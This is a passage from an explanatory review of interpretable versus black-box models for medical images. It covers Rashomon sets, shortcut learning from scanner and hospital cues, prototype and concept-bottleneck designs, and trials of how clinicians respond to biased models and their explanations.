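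A related argument treats simple models as a random sample from a larger class of models. If 1% of the models in that class are accurate, the chance that at least one of 500 simple models is accurate is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Semenova and colleagues call this setting artificial, because simple models are not a random sample.

They tested the theory on 38 public tabular datasets. For each one, they estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees with up to seven levels of splits, using a margin of five percentage points, and compared five standard learning methods. When the ratio was relatively large, all five methods, including the simpler ones, performed about equally well. When it was small, the methods performed similarly on some datasets but not on others.

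Even the ratios they call large were about 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that rate, the argument from chance holds only if there are about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, the number required for a 99% chance that at least one is accurate. Simple models presumably do well on these datasets because they can approximate the good complex ones, not because good models are common.

The experiments suggest running several very different methods on the same data, a check that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends. If the methods perform similarly, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

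### How noise helps simple models

Semenova and Rudin later asked why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise, meaning that the facts in the table don't fully determine the label. For example, nobody can be certain from a person's record whether they will be arrested within two years.

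In their account, noise makes a model's measured loss more variable, so a model that fits the training data well often does worse on new data. Developers notice this gap and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. In the simpler class, a larger share of models perform nearly as well as the best one, and these may include an even simpler model.

Label noise also has a more direct effect, which is to narrow the gap between models' error rates. Suppose one model misclassifies 5% of cases and another 10%. If a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, the first model's expected error rate becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, and the second's becomes 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so with a margin of three points, the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

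Semenova and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets by flipping up to 25% of the labels and listing all the sparse decision trees within the margin. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. They proved several parts of the argument under stated conditions, but acknowledged that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

### Applying the argument to medical images

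In her 2025 article, Rudin describes computer vision as "not noisy", because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair, and says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. She accepts that very complex neural networks now dominate such problems. Her main theoretical reason for expecting simple, accurate models therefore applies least clearly to images, including those used in radiology.

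Medical images probably fall between Rudin's two categories. A chest drain in an X-ray is about as clear as a chair in a photograph. Pneumonia is harder to determine from the image alone, and software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports adds more errors. A prediction of who will develop cancer in five years would be noisier still.

Besides noise, the argument needs a simple class of models that can imitate the complex one. Short lists of rules can do this for tables, but rules about individual pixels can't do it for images, because the same kind of tumour covers different pixels in different patients. Rudin agrees that using few pixels is not a sensible definition of interpretability, and Semenova and colleagues warned in 2019 that the trees in their experiments might not suit image data. Networks that compare images with prototypes are a more plausible simple class, but these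 theorems don't establish that they can closely imitate ordinary networks, so this has to be tested for each task.

Even where an accurate and simple model exists, it may be the wrong one. In the example of stars and moons, the three rules that fit the training images all belong to the Rashomon set, and an expert who could read them would choose the one based on shape. Rudin hopes people will use such sets this way, and here it would work.

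The metal token is a harder case because the rule based on it misclassifies 10% of the training hospital's patients, compared with 25% for the rule based on the real sign. With any margin below 15 percentage points, the Rashomon set excludes the rule that doctors would want. Choosing carefully among the most accurate models then can't help until the developer changes the data, for example by reweighting it or adding data from another hospital.

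The simplest accurate model may also rely entirely on a shortcut. In the COVIDx collection, image sharpness and contrast alone predicted the label, so a developer who followed the practical check and searched for a simple model could have found one that measured little else. If the model was interpretable, she would at least have known not to use it.

Researchers use the term *underspecification* when the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of many models a developer ends up with. Rudin and colleagues cite experiments by D'Amour and colleagues (2020) on several large tasks, including classifying eye and skin images. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, could greatly alter how the final model behaved. Two networks with the same internal accuracy may therefore depend on a shortcut to different degrees, and a hospital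 that buys one has no guarantee that it got the better one.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises post hoc explanations because even a perfectly faithful one describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Another training run might produce an equally accurate model that works differently inside. This is a serious problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about a disease from one model, but it matters less to a hospital, which needs to know what its own model does. An interpretable model is also only one member of the set, but people can see how it works.

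Small changes to the training data can produce a completely different decision tree, which many people consider a weakness of trees. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can choose the tree that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. She notes that other researchers disagree, and cites a 2019 review by Murdoch and colleagues.

Experts can only choose among models that a computer has found. An earlier algorithm produced a set of 1,365 sparse trees for the data used to study COMPAS, and people could explore them on a screen. Such searches take a lot of memory and time, even for small trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) reports a method that reduces both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost the whole set. A doctor might use it on a table of patient records to look for an accurate tree that ignores the "hospital"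 column. The method offers radiologists no similar choice, because image networks have millions of weights and no such column to ignore.

### Rudin's account of the pneumonia study

Rudin also discusses the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. She writes that the network was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of scanner. She claims that with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, "this issue would never have gone unnoticed."

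Zech and colleagues did use a post hoc explanation, in the form of activation maps that highlighted the metal tokens in the corners of the images. But the maps came from the network that identified hospitals, which the team probably would not have built unless they already suspected that hospitals mattered.

They found the inverted colours in the emergency department's X-rays only by looking through the images. A heat map might have highlighted the distinctive text on those X-rays, but probably not a change that affects the whole image.

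Rudin's claim about "even an explainable model" is also hard to reconcile with her objection that heat maps don't show how a network uses an image. If the maps are as uninformative as she argues, a developer can't rely on them to catch a shortcut.

Rudin's claim about interpretable models is more plausible but still too strong. A model that displayed patches of its training images might have shown lungs in which the air was white, and a radiologist would probably have noticed. But a patch with a faint scanner signature could look like normal lung to the same radiologist. Zech's experiment with altered prevalences did not require anyone to see the cue in an image, and it works equally well on a black box.

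## How interpretable image models work and whether they expose shortcuts

Rudin expects users of an interpretable model to be able to see when it relies on a scanner or a metal token. Two designs for image models make it possible to test this. One compares patches of a new image with prototypes taken from the training images. The other, the *concept bottleneck model*, first predicts named clinical findings and then computes the diagnosis from those findings alone. Both still use an ordinary neural network to turn pixels into features, and users may not be able to see a shortcut in that network.

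### Comparing patches with prototypes

The bird classifier that Rudin cited is ProtoPNet, which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies an image in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature patches. For the bird photographs the grid was 7 × 7, and each patch was a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model calculates its squared distance *d* from every feature patch by subtracting the lists, squaring the differences and adding them up.
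3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, *s* = ln[(*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*)], where *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each class, then turns the totals into probabilities.

Suppose a pneumonia detector has three prototypes and represents each patch with only two numbers, and *ε* is 0.0001. The haze prototype is (0.9, 0.2), and the closest patch in a new X-ray is (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01, so the similarity is ln(1.01/0.0101) = 4.6. The table adds invented distances for the other two prototypes.

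| Prototype | Class it supports | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | Pneumonia | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Metal token | Pneumonia | 0.0001 | 8.5 |
| Clear lung | Healthy | 0.04 | 3.3 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, pneumonia gets 13.1 points and healthy gets 3.3, which gives a probability of pneumonia above 99.9%. The token scores higher than the haze because tokens look almost identical to each other, while infections vary. A radiologist who saw the three patches and their scores would notice that most of the evidence for pneumonia came from the metal token.

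### How training chooses the prototypes

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + *λ*₁ × cluster cost + *λ*₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is small when every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is small when each image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

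The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature patch from a training image of the same class. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding image. Finally, the procedure freezes everything except the weights between prototypes and classes. It refits these, pushing the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a healthy lung, so it must be pneumonia".

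Replacing the prototypes can change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it moves each class total by at most

*m* × ln[(1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)],

where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and *δ*, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With the ten prototypes per class that they used, this bound is always above 6.9. The theorem therefore protects only images whose correct class leads by nearly 14 points or more, and developers still need to measure accuracy after the replacement.

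In classifying 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was more accurate than an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers for two of six designs and less accurate for the other four. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points (78.0% against 81.5%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combination can have 6,000 prototypes, more than anyone would review. A medical classifier with two classes would need far fewer prototypes.

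*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the training data. The first two reasons are sound, but the third depends on what the convolutional layers encode in the feature patches, which nobody can read.

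The picture of a prototype is also approximate. ProtoPNet stretches the grid of similarity scores to the size of the training image and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. As with Zech's activation maps, some of the pixels that produced a score may lie outside the box.

### Keeping prototypes on the lesion

Several of ProtoPNet's developers then tried it on mammograms. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) report in *IAIA-BL* that it did well on validation images while relying on medically irrelevant regions. Its interpretable design did not prevent it from learning shortcuts as other networks do, but did let the developers see which regions it used.

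Their solution, IAIA-BL, classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). It then predicts cancer from the three margin scores alone, using

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated,

and a fixed formula turns the result into a probability. A radiologist can inspect these weights and object to any that seem wrong.

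To keep prototypes off confounding regions, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. For the other training images, the team used a rectangle around the lesion. A mask *M* is 0 inside the marked region and 1 elsewhere. If *S*ⱼ is the map of similarity scores for prototype *j*, enlarged to the size of the image, the penalty for one image is

Σ ‖*M* × *S*ⱼ‖ over prototypes of the image's own class + Σ ‖*S*ⱼ‖ over all other prototypes.

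The bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If a prototype of the correct class scores 5 inside the marked region and 3 and 4 at two points outside it, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the score inside adds nothing. A prototype of the wrong class adds to the penalty wherever it responds.

IAIA-BL also averages the highest 5% of the similarity scores for each prototype, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest score. The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary network whose heat maps came from Grad-CAM.

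| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUC for cancer | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Share of the most highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share on the part of the margin that the radiologist marked | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL matched the black-box model, VGG-16, on margins and came close on cancer, but the test set had only 78 images for margins and 75 for cancer. The confidence intervals for cancer, 0.74 to 0.94 and 0.82 to 0.93, are wide enough that either model could be substantially better. The comparison slightly favours VGG-16, because the team kept the version of it that did best on the test images. Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer reached an AUC of 0.91. They had more information than the models but used ordinary monitors.

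The penalty targets nearly the same thing that this measure counts, so the rise from 51% to 94% shows that the penalty worked. The rise is weaker evidence that IAIA-BL avoids shortcuts. All the mammograms came from Duke University's hospitals, and Barnett and colleagues leave a test on data with known confounders to future work. A penalty based on location also can't stop the model from using a scanner's tint in the lesion itself, or a treatment mark inside the region a radiologist outlined.

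### Comparing the left and right breast

Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built a simpler model from part of it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Mirai consists of a convolutional network followed by a transformer that combines information from different images. AsymMirai keeps the convolutional network but replaces the rest with a direct comparison of matching areas in the left and right breasts. A large local difference means a higher predicted risk, and the model can show where it is.

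Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer* reports that the comparison used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients in an Emory University collection. Diagnostic Imaging describes the two models' AUCs as comparable, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the difference between breasts "approximated the predictive power of Mirai".

Mirai's results vary considerably between studies, so comparing another model with Mirai is informative only if both models are tested on the same patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, gives a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81 on test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. This index extends the AUC to the time until diagnosis. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* cites another evaluation in which Mirai's AUC over five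 years was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model.

*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance index of 0.63 in Mexican women. The index was 0.63 on Hologic machines (confidence interval 0.5 to 0.7) and 0.55 on IMS machines (0.4 to 0.7), but these intervals are too wide to show that the machine made a difference.

AsymMirai supports Rudin's view that a simpler model can often be about as accurate as a complicated one. But Donnelly and colleagues, who include Rudin, also conclude that differences between the breasts were key to how Mirai makes predictions. Rudin criticised this kind of inference about COMPAS, because two models can produce similar answers from different facts. The inference is somewhat safer here because AsymMirai uses Mirai's own features, but Mirai's transformer may still use them differently.

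Comparing the two breasts may protect AsymMirai against some shortcuts. If a scanner leaves the same imprint on both, much of it should cancel out. But a mark on only one side, such as the trace of an earlier operation, would stand out. AsymMirai could highlight the place, but its features still come from a black box, so a radiologist would have to work out what the model had responded to.

### Predicting findings before the diagnosis

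A concept bottleneck model outputs its findings in terms doctors already use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the dataset also used in the beer and refried beans experiment. One network predicted ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second, much smaller network used only those ten numbers to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

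Developers can train the two networks in three ways:

- *Independent.* The first network learns to predict the findings, and the second learns to predict severity from the findings that radiologists recorded.
- *Sequential.* The second network learns from the first one's predictions instead.
- *Joint.* Both learn together, with loss = *L*(diagnosis) + *λ* × Σ *L*(finding).

If *λ* is small, training can produce predicted findings that no longer match their names if this improves the diagnosis. At *λ* = 0, the model is an ordinary network trained only to predict the diagnosis.

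The bottleneck did not make the knee model less accurate. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the bird photographs, where the model predicted 112 attributes before naming the species, the error rate was 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

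Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the knee findings from an ordinary network after training it, by fitting a linear formula to its internal features. This was less accurate than reading the findings directly from a bottleneck model, which has them built in from the start. The typical error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck model.

A doctor can also correct the model. If it has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, the doctor can set that value to zero, and the second network recalculates the grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten predicted findings with the recorded ones reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either alone, but say that testing this would need studies with people.

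Corrections don't always help. In a joint model with *λ* = 0.01, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error, which suggests that the predicted values no longer represented the findings they were named after. Corrections also worked less well when the second network was a single linear formula, which is easier to interpret, than when it had three layers. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

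The main drawback is the number of labels required. Labeling ten findings for each of the 36,369 data points in the knee collection takes about 364,000 labels. Radiologists had already recorded them in this case, but most hospital archives contain only reports. With a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. That would mean using about 9,000 X-rays with 91,000 labeled findings instead of 36,000 X-rays with a grade alone, which could be worthwhile where images are scarce.

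### When a finding has its own shortcut

Koh and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck protects against shortcuts by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in the training images, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models.

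The bottleneck helped because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds. The background therefore predicted the attribute less well than it predicted the species. The error rate of 48.2% still suggests that the bottleneck models depended considerably on the background.

X-rays may offer less of this protection. In Zech's collection, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and presumably so were findings such as haze in the lungs. The first network could then learn to use the hospital as a cue for haze. If it reported haze that wasn't there, the second network would predict pneumonia from a false finding, even if it had learned the correct link between the two. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed validation set can hide this problem, because a network that uses the cue may predict the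 findings accurately on that set.

The bottleneck does make such an error easier to catch in an individual patient. A radiologist who reads "haze: present" can look for the haze and correct the entry if she finds none. But she would not learn that the hospital's metal token had caused the mistake.

### Leakage through the predicted findings

The findings can also carry information that their names don't suggest. Most bottleneck models pass on a probability for each finding, such as 0.91, and the second network can extract this extra information from small differences between probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) examined this problem, called *leakage*, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

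Suppose a model gives haze a probability of 0.91 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.81 in X-rays from another. A doctor reads both as "haze present", but the second network can tell the hospitals apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *y* is the diagnosis, *c* the findings as yes-or-no values and *ĉ* the predicted probabilities. The formula gives the reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis that comes from the probabilities after the yes-or-no findings are known.

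Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients with haze, and 90% of those at the first have the disease but 10% of those at the second. Half of all patients with haze then have the disease, so knowing only that haze is present leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a patient has it. The probabilities also identify the hospital, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits. The doctor could not tell from the list of findings that the model was using the hospital.

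*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial images whose labeled concepts contained no information about the class. A bottleneck model that passed on probabilities was still highly accurate. When it could pass on only yes-or-no values, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have.

Developers can run a similar check on a medical model by rounding its findings to yes or no and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Some loss may be legitimate, because rounding also removes real doubt about faint findings. The method in the 2022 paper preserves some of this doubt by making each prediction several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, rounding the findings each time and averaging the diagnoses.

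Yes-or-no values may not fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that leakage may remain whatever form the findings take, and show that one finding can encode several concepts even when training discourages correlations between findings. Ten yes-or-no values allow 1,024 combinations, so a jointly trained model could mark a rarely important finding as "present" for every X-ray from one hospital, losing only a little accuracy on that finding.

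Independent training does not reward this kind of code, because it trains the second network only on the recorded findings, not on the first network's predictions. It was slightly less accurate than joint training on the knee images and four percentage points less accurate on the bird images. Some of joint training's advantage may therefore have come from leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest using leaked information to look for findings missing from the list. If the probabilities predict the disease much better than the yes-or-no values do, doctors may have left out a sign that matters. They would have to examine the images to find out whether it was a sign of disease or of a scanner.

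### Planted tags in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) directly compared interpretable models with post hoc explanations in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added artificial confounders to chest X-rays and tested whether six methods revealed a classifier's use of those confounders. Five were post hoc methods applied to a black box, and the sixth was an interpretable model called Attri-Net.

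Attri-Net creates a separate map for each disease, showing how the X-ray would have to change for that disease to disappear. It then bases its prediction for the disease on that map alone. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), which introduced it, reports performance comparable to the state of the art on three collections of chest X-rays. The black-box model in that comparison was ResNet50, a standard image network.

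In the test with planted confounders, Attri-Net and SHAP did best. SHAP is a post hoc method that estimates how much each part of an image adds to the score. The result supports Rudin's claim that an interpretable model can expose a shortcut, but not her claim that developers need one to do so, since SHAP exposed these shortcuts too. The choice of explanation method may matter more than whether the explanation is built into the model.

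*Attri-Net* (2024) demonstrates such a discovery with an experiment that added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of patients with an enlarged heart. Besides a map for each patient, Attri-Net has a typical map for each disease, called a *class centre*. The text was clearly legible in the class centre for enlarged hearts. A developer could have found it there without knowing about it in advance or choosing the right patient to examine, as many heat maps require.

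The text also appeared faintly in the centre for edema (fluid in the lungs), although nobody had linked the tag to edema. *Attri-Net* attributes this to edema and enlarged hearts often occurring together. If so, a shortcut for one disease can spread to the diagnosis of another, and a developer who checked only enlarged hearts would miss the effect on edema.

Attri-Net's developers then added guidance about which image regions the model should use, and the text disappeared from the class centres. Because the model's predictions are computed from its maps, this is better evidence that the model changed than the same disappearance from a post hoc heat map. Adding and removing the tag in test images, as Adebayo's team did, would measure how much the tag still influenced predictions.

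### Deleting a confounded prototype

Developers can repair a prototype model more directly by deleting the prototype that shows the wrong thing. A black box has no comparable part to remove. For example, when the pneumonia detector with the metal token gives a healthy patient similarity scores of 1.3 for haze, 8.5 for the token and 4.6 for clear lung, pneumonia gets 9.8 points against 4.6 and the model raises a false alarm. Without the token prototype, pneumonia gets only 1.3 points and its probability falls to about 4%.

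Barnett and colleagues started IAIA-BL with 15 prototypes and kept 11. Deleting the other four lowered the AUC for margin type by only 0.004 and raised the share of the most highlighted area that was inside the lesion from 93% to just 94%. The penalty during training was therefore mostly responsible for keeping the highlighted area inside the lesion.

An automatic rule is less likely to find prototypes that show shortcuts, especially when the shortcut predicts the label well. Chen and colleagues remove a prototype when the training patches most similar to it come from a mixture of classes, which usually means that it shows background. In the original metal token example, 90% of the images with the token showed disease. Most of the patches closest to a token prototype would come from one class, so the rule would probably keep that prototype.

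Deleting a prototype also leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. If their feature patches across the image encode the hospital it came from, a prototype that appears to show haze may also carry that information. Retraining could produce another prototype that matches the token, because the ordinary loss would again reward the resemblance. Developers would need to add a penalty such as IAIA-BL's, or change the data.

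### Compression artefacts in every patch

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested what prototypes show when a cue is spread across the whole image. They trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species after heavily compressing the images of 100 of them with JPEG. JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail, and the traces it left were hard for people to see. A medical dataset could contain a similar pattern if one hospital compressed its images and another did not.

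| Network used for the features | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy with no images compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose images had been compressed in training. If these species made up half the test images, ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell by about 71 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of those species.

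Their explanations did not reveal this. The model matched a prototype showing a bird's head with the head of a bird in the test image, as an expert would. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the model the uncompressed version of the same image, the similarity score fell sharply, although the heads still looked alike. The picture correctly showed which patches the model had compared, but not which properties had made the model score them as similar.

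In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues altered small areas of a photograph of a bird, too slightly for people to notice, until the model matched its prototype of a head to the bird's stomach. The model still named the species correctly. On random samples of 200 images, they could make at least one of the five strongest prototypes match the wrong place in 99.5% of cases for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. Such changes are unlikely to happen to an X-ray by accident, so the compression experiment is more worrying for hospitals.

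Training on randomly compressed images of every species largely solved the accuracy problem. ResNet-18 then scored 74.7% with the compressed test images and 76.3% without compression. The similarity scores also became more stable, though not completely. But developers can use this fix only if they know that compression is the cue, and the prototypes did not show this. Deleting prototypes would not have helped, because any patch from a compressed image contains traces of compression.

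These were photographs of birds, and Hoffmann and colleagues only suspect that noise in MRI or ultrasound images would have the same effect. Bender's study makes this plausible, because the photoacoustic devices in it left fingerprints even in tiny patches of their images. A prototype taken from one of those images could show an artery but match other images partly by their sensor noise.

A concept bottleneck model can hide shortcuts in a similar way. If a scanner's tint makes lungs look slightly cloudier, the model may report a higher probability of haze, and its list of findings has no entry for the scanner. A radiologist can overrule the model when the lungs are plainly clear. When the haze is faint, she has only her own uncertain reading to compare with the model's, and she can't tell from the output that the scanner raised the probability.

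## What clinicians do when a model shows its reasons

When a heat map or prototype reveals a bad reason for a diagnosis, someone still has to notice it and reject the diagnosis. Both post hoc explanation and interpretable design depend on this step.

Experiments in which clinicians see a model's reasons measure whether they trust the model more, whether they diagnose more accurately when it is sound, and whether they reject its output when it is faulty. Trust is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. A systematic review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that heat maps increased clinicians' trust in a model and their sense of understanding it, but had a limited or unclear effect on diagnostic accuracy and over-reliance.

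Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), and 88% thought it important for AI to explain its diagnoses. Across all types of explanation in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Only half of the radiologists in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) agreed that explainable models can reveal bias.

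Clinicians' opinions of AI advice may also differ from how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it. A useful experiment therefore has to record the diagnoses clinicians make.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan had earlier shown that networks can use age and body mass index as shortcuts. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, they tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from such networks. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. The team randomly assigned 226 to see the model's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

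Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Two cases came without AI to establish a baseline, six came with AI, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

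In three of the six AI cases, the clinicians saw a standard model's predictions. In the other three, one of the three diagnoses came from a biased model. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists the biases, of which each clinician encountered only one:

- Pneumonia was highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over.
- Heart failure was highly likely in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
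- COPD was highly likely whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Without AI, 73% of the clinicians' assessments were correct. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss. Most of the drop came from lower specificity, which makes sense because the biased models' errors were false alarms. If a model without heat maps misled clinicians this badly in more than about a fifth of cases, the harm would outweigh its benefit in the rest (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20).

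The models' flaws were easy to see in the heat maps. For the pneumonia model, the team took a network trained to predict age and told clinicians it detected pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows its map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlights the collarbones and vertebrae instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the predictions.

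Clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when biased models came with explanations and by more when they didn't, so the results don't show that heat maps made clinicians worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions only the 9.1-point drop, which could give the impression that they did.

It is unclear why the maps helped so little. Hospital clinicians may not know how to read a heat map, and radiologists might have done better. Some participants may have thought that signs of old age were reasonable evidence for pneumonia. The trial was an online survey, so mistakes harmed no patients, and the participants were younger than average.

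### Wrong advice and over-reliance

Clinicians often follow wrong advice when they can't see the reasons for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists thought they were getting suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

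| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real products may be wrong less often than this invented one, but clinicians may find rare errors harder to catch. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the model was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%). Pathologists adopted its wrong prediction in 93 of them (77.5%). They would have made some of the same mistakes unaided, so the model did not cause all 93 errors.

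Physicians can rely too much on a model and still be more accurate overall with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without it to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had first answered correctly and the model then gave wrong advice, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

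Changing how clinicians use a model's advice may help more than adding an explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software prompted them to think the case through.

### Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

An explanation could reduce over-reliance if it looked less convincing when the prediction was wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. They compared Grad-CAM heat maps with three interpretable models, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heat map is part of the calculation. ProtoTree uses prototypes as the steps of a decision tree.

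In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The last column below covers images that the model classified correctly.

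| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed incorrect predictions | Chose the correct species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the incorrect predictions. ProtoPNet and BagNet helped them doubt a single wrong prediction somewhat more than Grad-CAM did. Participants believed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones by about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet, 18 with BagNet and 5 with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did best when participants could compare four explanations, but that advantage disappeared when the model had misclassified the image. Participants then found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The results therefore don't favour either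 interpretable models or heat maps in general.

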